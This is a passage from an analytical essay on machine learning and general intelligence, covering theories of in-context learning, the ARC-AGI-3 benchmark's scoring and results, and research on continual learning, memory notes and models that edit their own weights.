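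The other account, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, is that the model uses the examples as evidence about which task it faces. By Bayes' rule:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(examples | task) × P(task)

If the prompt shows only that 2 becomes 4, the rule could be "double it" or "add two", and the model should favour whichever was more common in its training text. If the prompt also shows that 3 becomes 5, only "add two" is left.

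The critics' case is stronger if examples in a prompt only help a model to recognise a task from its training, because the model should then fail at a new one. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that giving the examples random labels often did little to reduce accuracy, which suggests that the models mainly used them to recognise the task. But in 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues found that large models could follow examples with reversed labels, such as "negative" for a favourable film review, so those models were learning something from the prompt that contradicted their training.

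Neither account fits real language models exactly. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found in 2023 that the order of the examples affects a language model learning from its prompt differently from how it affects ordinary training steps. Order shouldn't affect an ideal Bayesian reasoner at all if the examples are independent. The two accounts are compatible, since Bayes' rule specifies which answer the evidence supports, and a training step is one way to calculate an answer.

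Newer tests measure how much a model can learn from a long document. For *CL-bench* (2026), Shihan Dou and colleagues wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on material a model is unlikely to know, such as the rules of an invented game. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved about 24%, but an answer had to meet every item on a checklist that averaged about 17 items. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each item would pass only about 24% of 17-item checklists. The result is good evidence that the models of early 2026 didn't apply long documents reliably, but it doesn't show that they learned little from them.

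### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in which the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, with no document to learn from. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until they act.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how the designers tried to make each game new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught, so a player who passes the first by luck should soon get stuck.

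The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. It paid them for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and half of their attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. It then scored models by how many actions they needed compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 0.1 squared, or 1%. A model that takes 20 actions scores 25%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise systems that try everything until something works. Thinking and using tools don't count as actions.

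The paper's 1% example couldn't occur in an official test under the paper's own rules. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the model in the example would have to stop after 50 actions and would score zero. The slowest successful model would score 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a seven-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 7, so the first contributes at most 1/28 of the game's score, or 3.6%. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished only the first level of one such game, in 37 actions, and scored 2.04%. That score implies a human baseline of about 28 actions for the level.

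A model can also score above 100% on a level by beating the baseline. The paper's text caps a level's score at 115%, but the printed formula squares 1.15, which allows 132%. This discrepancy makes little difference to the final score because no game can score more than 100%.

### Which humans set the baseline?

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline for each game was originally set by the second-best of ten first-time players. This was a demanding standard for "human" performance, because someone who needed one and a half times as many actions as that player would have scored 44%.

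The foundation soon changed the baseline for each level to the median player among those who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one game an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, however well the person played afterwards. At the same time, the foundation raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level no longer spoils the score for an otherwise excellent game.

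The new baseline still leaves out everyone who got stuck, and a game needed only two finishers to qualify. The foundation's table for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, shows that players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that humans "reliably score >90%", which can't be true of ordinary players. In one public game only two of twelve people reached the end, so the baseline for its last level comes from two unusually good players. A model that matches the baseline on hard levels therefore does better than a typical person.

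The models scored close to zero in early 2026 because they hardly finished any levels. Squaring the ratio can't have made much difference. A model has to finish a level within five times the human number of actions, so squaring can lower its score on that level by at most a factor of five. Without squaring, a total of 0.5% would have been at most 2.5%.

### From 0.5% to 30%

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best published score, 0.37%. After the change of baseline, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score for the release, at 0.50%. A model would get about the same score if it finished only the first level, at human speed, in eight of the 55 games used to test commercial models.

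GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better, at 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of their play to find out why. The foundation wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding assistants compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 hadn't returned its reasoning in the official test, so the foundation got its explanations from separate runs designed to elicit them.

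The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to rotate a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had identified the keys that rotated and dipped the container, but it never combined them into a plan.

Models also misidentified new games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat, and wasted moves testing that idea. We would expect this from a learner that uses the prompt mainly to choose among familiar tasks.

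Winning a level could also mislead a model. In the seven-level game, Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that clicking teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it won anyway. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, and Opus kept using a version of this theory until the run ended.

The two models made different mistakes. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to stick with it. In a game based on reflections, it named the mirror effect but kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

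By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and become the first commercial model that the foundation had verified as finishing a whole game. According to the foundation's analysis, which Alberto quotes, Sol almost always worked out the main rules but failed at planning when a solution needed a long chain of steps. For earlier models, the main obstacle had been understanding the game.

Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it finished five games no model had finished before, four of them at or above the human baseline. It also turned some puzzles into algebra, writing equations for reflections, which the foundation's researchers hadn't seen a model do.

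### Astra and the two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September came from two harnesses. With the standard harness, a model that wants to remember a rule has to copy it into its visible reply every time, because the harness discards its hidden reasoning after each move. The provider harness keeps that reasoning and condenses long records. ARC Prize published the results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

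| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More thinking usually helped a great deal with the standard harness but hardly mattered with the provider harness. A likely reason is that the standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each move, so the model has to work out the game again each time, and more effort lets it do so properly. However, Astra did twice as well with reasoning set to "none" as with it set to "low". The foundation doesn't explain this difference, but perhaps with no hidden reasoning Astra did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. The provider harness was also cheaper, at about $17,000 to $23,000 per run compared with $26,000 to $50,000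 for the standard harness.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with the provider harness and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. But the title overstates the harness's role. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar tools in July, and that was on the easier public games, so most of Astra's lead over Sol must come from the model.

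According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet had already ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. But he said general-purpose settings open to every customer were "fair game", as long as testers reported the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

The standard harness is better for comparing models because it tests every company's model in the same way. The provider harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since the people in San Francisco could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier.

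The gap between the harnesses has persisted. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these results from December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Three companies now have models that do well at these games in at least one of the two conditions, so Astra's result was not a fluke of one model.

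### Fewer moves than people

With the provider harness and maximum reasoning, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. The foundation had expected that even a model able to finish a game would need to explore much more than a person, and that this would continue to separate people from machines. The foundation says brute-force methods still need that extra exploration. Leading models, however, either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do.

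Astra's notes help explain how. For each game, it made up a shorthand to record the position, the rules and its plan. One entry reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's location and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. A player with an accurate record of the rules can try out moves on paper instead of in the game. In a separate test that let Astra write and run programs, it built a maze solver for one game, then added programs to deal with guards and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. People had no such tools, so the foundation doesn't treat that test as a comparison with them.

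Astra finished most levels of games with unfamiliar rules in about half the moves that people used. This is strong evidence against the claim that a language model always needs far more experience than a person to learn something new. AlphaStar, by contrast, needed more than a thousand years of play to master one game. Astra's enormous pretraining gave it far more knowledge at the start, but Bouchard's argument about jobs depends on how much additional experience a system needs for the next task.

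Because thinking doesn't count as an action, a model could use thousands of tokens on each move and still appear efficient. In a game that waits for the player, this only adds time and expense. The delay would matter much more when driving a car or negotiating by telephone.

Cost is a rough measure of the effort involved. The best run with the provider harness cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the model cost about 27 times as much. The foundation also compares the model's cost with that of the electricity a brain would use, which is less than a tenth of a cent per game. That comparison is less useful because the price of running a model covers hardware and profit as well as power.

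The games are also unusually easy to learn from in one respect. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one careful experiment can establish what a key does. A salesperson who tries a new pitch and loses the customer learns much less, because the customer might have refused anyway. Learning from feedback like this requires comparing many cases and not reading too much into the first few, a skill ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test. Its games also have fixed goals that the player can discover, whereas many jobs require deciding which goal is worth pursuing.

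### Had the models practised?

Training on similar puzzles could explain some of these scores, as with the ARC grid puzzles. The foundation's rules exclude systems prepared specially for the benchmark, but it can't inspect what companies trained on. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public, and suggests that such training may explain part of its improvement.

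Some outside evidence supports this. Guanghan Ning runs Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less on it than on ARC-AGI-3, and roughly tied with two models that it had beaten or was expected to beat easily. In a game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same type, though his test can't identify what Anthropic used. The low score on that one game could also be chance.

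The foundation's own competition shows how much deliberate preparation can raise scores. In a 2025 trial with a few early games, the winning system scored 12.58%, mostly by learning which actions changed the screen. In 2026 a team called Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, Faisal reports, using an open-source system that runs without internet access. The runner-up finished only 1.4 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. These teams could design their systems around the format, but the systems still had to play games they had never seen. Their success shows that a system nobody would call generally intelligent can score highly, though it doesn't show that OpenAI designed its system this way.

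A commenter on Alberto's essay said in advance that even a score of 100% would be "irrelevant", because companies always beat such tests by building large collections of similar games. That may be right, but it doesn't justify dismissing every success. If practice on similar games explains Astra's score, Astra should do much worse at games of a clearly different kind. Witness-style tests could check this, and would be more informative than another point on ARC-AGI-3.

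Soon after the benchmark's launch, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That improvement came within six months. ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI, which is consistent with its statement at the launch that beating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI.

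Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, calls the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He finds its use of symbolic notes "extraordinarily" vindicating, since he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. The vindication is only partial, because critics who wanted symbols often expected that engineers would have to build them in, whereas Astra wrote its own notation as it played. Marcus adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He is right to question its robustness, which can't be determined from the games.

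The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, similarly describe its subject as open-ended innovation. Such a test will be harder to score than a game with a known goal, where the designers can count moves. They will have to decide what makes an idea new and whether it is any good.

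## Can a model keep what it learns after it is deployed?

GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in one session, but doing so doesn't change its weights. Without its notes, it would have to work out the game again the next day. It lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting knowledge or skill after deployment without losing older knowledge.

### Learning on the job

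In the best-known version of this argument, made in mid-2025, Patel said that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. A new employee may be of little use for the first month, but after six months knows which client hates phone calls and which of last year's mistakes to avoid. A language model may do better than the employee on the first day, but it starts the hundredth day from the same point, apart from any notes somebody has kept.

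In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do this. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked why people are worth hiring. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so someone would have to build a training pipeline for this laboratory's slides, then another for its next small task. A person can learn such tasks from experience and a colleague's comments.

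Patel also draws a conclusion from AI companies' spending on artificial practice environments, in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He concedes that it makes sense to teach common tools once instead of in every company. A company that expects models to learn on the job in three years also still has products to sell this year, which weakens his argument. But the spending suggests that no company had solved on-the-job learning in 2025.

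Sutskever agreed with Patel that continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In their interview, he compared the system he wants to build to a bright, eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that simply scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Patel forecast that a company would release something in 2026 that counted as progress, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

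Some critics make a stronger claim, that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitation. Suppose a network learns to predict a game-playing program's moves as the program improves over a million games, and we then freeze the network's weights. The network may imitate the program well at any stage it has seen. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to compute in its activations how the program's weights would change over the next million games. In the same way, a language model can write like someone who has or hasn't studied a branch of mathematics, but it can't go through the years of study that build a new field.

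The claim is plausible for a model with frozen weights and nothing else. Attention heads can reproduce a few steps of training within the context window, but that is very different from reproducing millions. The claim doesn't apply if an engineer attaches an ordinary program that collects the model's experience and trains the weights on it, because the lasting learning then comes from training rather than imitation. Whether such a program can work depends on a problem researchers have known about for more than 35 years.

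### Why new training erases old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on new ones. A very small network is enough to show how it happens. Suppose that it predicts the price of a café order by adding a weight for each coffee and a weight for each cake. Task A consists of orders for one coffee and one cake, which cost £6. Task B consists of orders for a coffee alone, which cost £4. The correct weights are therefore 4 for coffee and 2 for cake. After each order, training changes each weight as follows:

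change = 0.5 × (true price − predicted price) × number of that item

1. The network trains on task A, with both weights starting at 0. The first error is £6, so both weights rise to 3. The prediction is now right, and nothing in these orders could reveal that the two items have different prices.
2. The network starts task B and predicts £3 for a coffee. The error is £1, so the coffee weight rises to 3.5, then to 3.75, and gradually approaches 4.
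3. The cake weight stays at 3, because no order in task B includes a cake.
4. The network now predicts £7 for a coffee and a cake. It has lost task A.

| Stage | Coffee weight | Cake weight | Coffee and cake (true price £6) | Coffee alone (true price £4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task A | 3 | 3 | £6 | £3 |
| After one step of task B | 3.5 | 3 | £6.50 | £3.50 |
| After all of task B | 4 | 3 | £7 | £4 |
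| After training on both together | 4 | 2 | £6 | £4 |

The last row shows that the network had room for both tasks. It lost task A because both tasks use the coffee weight, and training on task B never measured the error on task A. A language model has billions of weights, but many contribute to several skills. Training it on a company's contracts can therefore change weights it needs for chemistry. Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more, so scale alone may not solve the problem.

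IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies into replay, regularisation and added capacity. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, so the café network would train on both kinds of order and learn the correct prices. This works well, but someone has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. Developers can continue training the existing weights and mix in only a sample of the old data, so Transformer's claim that they must retrain a model on everything it has already learned plus the new material is too strong.

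Regularisation discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. A well-known version, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 as elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss for the new task, L_B:

L = L_B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depended on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty pulls on the coffee weight as strongly as the new data do, the weight stops at 3.5. The network then gets both orders wrong by 50p.

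Adding capacity means giving a new task its own weights. We could add a third weight to the café network, worth £1, that applies only when someone orders a coffee alone. Both predictions would then be right, but the network would still predict £3 for a cake alone, when the true price is £2, because it would have stored an exception without learning the prices. Replay could do better here because it fitted one set of weights to all the orders.

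### Notes instead of weights

Most products that appear to remember their users do not change the model's weights. Transformer explains that Claude stores information from earlier chats in a separate database. With retrieval, software searches such a database for material relevant to the current request and adds it to the context window. Many systems also use compaction, which replaces older parts of a long session with a summary.

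Anthropic introduced a further step, which it calls dreaming, for its Claude agents in May 2026, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents*. Between sessions, the system reviews past work and stored notes for recurring mistakes and for methods that gave better results, then reorganises the notes without changing the model's weights. Developers can choose how often this happens and review the changes before they take effect.

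Anthropic has also tested how well its models keep notes while playing the video game Pokémon Red, in which players earn badges as they progress. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports the results after about 10,000 steps:

| Model | Files | Length of notes | Badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | 413 | almost 1 million characters | 1 |
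| Fable 5 (2026) | 10 | about 43,000 characters | 4 |

Sonnet often opened a new file for each battle, object and character. These notes soon went out of date. Sonnet once spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable wrote down only what it could not look up again in the game, such as the strategies it had tried. At four characters to a token, Fable's notes come to about 11,000 tokens, so it could have read them all at once. Sonnet's come to about 250,000, more than its context window could hold. Fable is also a much stronger model, so we can't credit the extra badges to its notes alone.

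A second experiment better isolates the effect of a note. Claude had to cross a cave system from west to east, using a building near the western entrance as a landmark. It had wrongly noted that the building was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed. It fell from the same ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave. Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on the same notes, and the model corrected the mistake after comparing them with the full record of the session. With the corrected note, it reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

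This is good evidence that reviewing notes can repair a lasting error, though it is one selected case. It also shows how much damage a wrong note can do when a model relies on it. The correction was a single, easily stated fact. Patel's complaint was about skills that are hard to put into words, as in his comparison with teaching the saxophone through written advice. Pokémon tests those skills much less.

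### Training on new experience

Developers who want to change a model's behaviour without disturbing its original weights often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA leaves it frozen and trains a small addition:

W′ = W + BA

LoRA adapts a model by adding the product of two narrow tables, A and B, to a table of weights, W, of the same shape as the product. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B, if each is eight numbers wide, have 65,536 between them, or about 0.4% as many. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models this way. Removing the product restores the original model, but the product can still interfere with older skills while it is in use. Transformer compares LoRA to sticking notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but would be an unwieldy way to turn the book into a motorcycle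 repair manual.

LoRA still requires a training run for each addition. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, which shortens this step with a second network that learns in advance what additions training tends to produce. This network can then read a new document and generate an addition almost immediately, so the model can use the document's content without keeping the text in its context window. But reading documents is only part of what a new employee does, and someone still has to decide which documents to store in the weights and how to combine hundreds of additions.

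Test-time training helped systems solve the ARC grid puzzles, but it doesn't give them a lasting memory, because they usually discard the changes to their weights after each task.

In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT tried letting a model write its own training material. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes their system, SEAL, as two loops:

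1. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes statements that restate it or follow from it.
2. The system trains the model on these statements, using LoRA, and then tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage.
3. In the outer loop, the system keeps the sets of statements that led to better answers and trains the model to write more like them.

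A model with about seven billion weights answered about 33% of the questions correctly before any of this training. Training it on the original passage barely helped, but after SEAL's training it reached about 47%. The comparison shows that the form of the training material matters. A passage may state a fact in only one way, while a question can present it in another, and the model's own statements cover more of these ways.

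SEAL's outer loop needs questions with known answers to identify which statements were useful, and everyday work rarely provides such questions. Zweiger and colleagues also found that the model lost some of what it had learned from earlier passages as it trained on later ones.

### Google's fast and slow weights

Researchers at Google have tried to build lasting memory into the network. Their Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network whose weights change when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. In *Introducing Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz and Mirrokni extended the idea to several blocks of weights that change at different rates. Fast blocks respond to the latest text, while slow ones protect older knowledge. Hope, a model that used this approach, did better than standard designs on language and reasoning tests. But the tested models had at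 most 1.3 billion weights and the margin was small, according to The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Google's next paper partly agrees with him. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, say that Nested Learning only postpones forgetting, because new knowledge still has to fit into the same capacity. Their new method alternates between two phases:

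1. While awake, the model takes in new material and stores it in fast, temporary weights.
2. When sleep begins, it stops taking input and switches on some previously unused weights in a slower block.
3. The model, still using its temporary memory, produces training material. A version with the extra weights learns to reproduce it, which transfers the new knowledge to the slower block.
4. The system clears the temporary weights for use the next day.
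5. The model then generates further practice examples that mix different areas of its knowledge, and trains on the most useful ones. Google's researchers also call this stage dreaming.

Their most relevant test taught a model several unfamiliar languages one after another. Two of them were Manchu and Kalamang, according to TGRT Haber's *Yapay zekâda yeni dönem*. With ordinary further training, learning a new language made the model worse at translating the earlier ones. With the sleep method, that ability hardly declined, according to Search Engine Journal, which cites Google's own account of October 2026. On the questions that SEAL had used, the sleep method scored 48.9% and SEAL scored 46.7%.

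This is the best evidence here that a language model can gain lasting knowledge in stages without much forgetting, because the language test measures the same failure as the café example. The evidence is still early. Google used models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, did not report what resources a period of sleep requires, and said nothing about using the method in products. Search Engine Journal found no replication by another group. The new knowledge also arrived as prepared documents, not as the confusing experience of an ordinary working day, and learning a few languages in sequence is a short test compared with a career. If each period of sleep uses up spare weights, the system must eventually grow or start overwriting what it has learned.

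Another difficulty, according to Search Engine Journal, is that nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a wrong fact from a model's long-term weights without damaging other facts, though it is easy to correct while still in temporary memory. In the Pokémon test, by contrast, correcting a mistaken note meant changing an entry in a file.

Another paper titled *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, uses sleep for a narrower purpose. The model goes over its recent context several times and stores the result in fast weights before clearing the context. The researchers tested this on controlled, artificial tasks. The blog post *long context models need time to consolidate* gives a good reason for such a step. A system that has to reason from old material needs it in a form that helps with that reasoning, not only as a copy.

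### Models that edit weights directly

In November 2026 two groups reported that language models could rewrite weights without ordinary training. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 0.8 billion weights. The small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra ran tests, traced the repetition to a pattern in two layers, and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the small model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

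Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, checked what the edit had added. He reproduced the improvement, but also stopped most of the repetition by training 1,398 well-chosen weights in the ordinary way, which took a few minutes on one processor. With up to 32,768 tokens per answer, the model scored 52.1% with Astra's edit and 45.7% with Syed's. With 4,096 tokens, the scores were 6.7% and 39.5%. The repetition occurred in the model's thinking mode, and with that mode turned off the unedited model scored 41.0%. Syed concludes that his edits made the thinking mode usable but added little reasoning ability. Astra's edit may have added somewhat more when the model had plenty of tokens, and combining it with one of Syed's edits raised the score to 62.2%.

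Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, suggested another reason for caution in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. He thinks Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on accounts of people doing the same. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a related study, leading models edited weaker ones and roughly matched the results of ordinary training. The study concluded that the method "adds legibility, not accuracy", meaning that people could read the changes in the weights.

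Two weeks after Takehi's report, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) described a model that edited its own weights. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python program that could read and change its weights. The program blocked ordinary training, so the model had to choose each change itself. It could run itself up to 20 times to test its ideas. The researchers' software checked each proposed edit on practice problems that the model couldn't see, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit.

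The model submitted edits in three of eight sessions and withdrew them in the other five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems that no session had used. It uniformly raised one setting that affects how fast certain layers lose their running summary of earlier text. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. Like Astra's edit, this one seems mostly to have helped the model finish answers it could already work out.

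Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. The numbers do rise, but the three gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points are not cumulative. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the last, so the gains came from separate attempts to improve the same model. Three separate results would appear in rising order by chance one time in six.

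In another experiment, the researchers made a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one layer with noise, after which the copy solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. It found the damaged table of weights and capped its extreme values, which restored the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the damaged table would have restored it to 55.0%, but the model also made unnecessary changes elsewhere. Versions with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights failed at both self-improvement and repair.

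The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), produced by an automated newsroom, found no independent replication by 26 November. If the result holds up, the diagnosis is impressive, and the change lasts after the session ends. But the model repaired a fault that interfered with skills it already had, whereas the biologist in Patel's example needs a model to learn a distinction it doesn't yet have, then another the following week, and keep both.

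### Are notes enough?

By late November 2026, these methods for updating a model's weights from experience were still research on small or medium-sized models, while the companies' products relied on notes. Unless Anthropic has unpublished results, Douglas's prediction for 2026 looks too optimistic. The delay matters less if notes and long contexts can serve the same purpose.

A reader who commented on Patel's December essay argued that, with enough varied practice in training, a model could learn to enter any new situation, work out what to do and leave itself good notes. The notes would probably fit in the model's context window. Suppose that an employee learns a page of useful facts, or 500 tokens, every working day. After a year, or 250 working days, the notes come to 125,000 tokens, and several companies offer windows of one or two million. But a model that reads all its notes for each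 of 1,000 short requests a day must process 125 million extra tokens daily. Retrieval reduces the processing by loading only a few pages, but the system then has to pick out the relevant ones. Fan and colleagues point out that knowledge in the weights adds no processing to each answer.

It is harder to say whether notes can give a model a skill. A lawyer who has read 500 of a client's contracts may notice at once that a clause is odd. A model with the same contracts on file can find similar clauses if it searches for them, but nothing may prompt it to search. The macrophage example is less clear than Patel suggests. A colleague can't fully describe how a macrophage differs from a lookalike, but the notes could include labelled pictures, and the model might learn the difference from those each time it opened them.

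Frozen weights also have advantages. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that companies trust a model partly because what worked yesterday should work today, whereas a model that kept learning could behave differently for each user. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, warned that once a deployed model's weights change, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. Notes can also change what a model does, but people can read, correct and delete them.

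The reader of Patel's essay also suggested that a company's many copies of a model could learn together. The model might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn each new skill, but tens of thousands of copies could collect that data, and the company could train the next version on it. This might work well for office tasks that thousands of customers share. It wouldn't help with one laboratory's unusual slides, or with winning a war, the reader's own example of something nobody can practise in a thousand places at once.

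A fair test would give copies of one model the same unfamiliar job for three months, with the same corrections from experienced staff. One copy would have no memory between sessions, another would keep notes, and a third would keep notes and have its weights trained on the work. A new employee would do the job alongside them. Each week, the researchers would give all four new cases, so that looking up an old answer wouldn't be enough. They would also check that the third copy had kept its original skills. They would have to record the cost and avoid switching to a newer model halfway through, because they couldn't then separate the effects of learning from those of the upgrade.

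If the copy with notes improved as much and for as long as the employee, without any change to its weights, Patel's argument would fail for that job. If it levelled off after two weeks while the copy that also trained its weights kept improving, notes would not be enough. If both copies levelled off while the employee kept improving, current methods for changing weights would not be enough either. The Pokémon experiments are a small step towards such a test, but they don't compare notes with weight changes or include a person learning the same job.

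## Do any of these arguments prove a limit in principle?

A three-month trial could show that today's methods of lasting learning fall short, but a claim that no language model can ever reach general intelligence needs a proof. The proof has to specify which systems it covers and define the ability they lack. Its premise also has to stay true when engineers add tools, memory or further training, as companies do. The argument that a model with frozen weights can't learn continually by imitation fails this last requirement, because engineers can retrain the weights.

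A proof that language models have some limit may be sound, but if people would fail in the same way, it can't explain why people are generally intelligent and language models are not.

### Do errors build up until every long answer fails?

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, declared that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". He supposed that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct then follows the same formula as the chance of completing a long Tower of Hanoi solution:

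P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model makes one error per 1,000 tokens, the probability that a 10,000-token answer contains no errors is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. LeCun describes this on his slide as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling such models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

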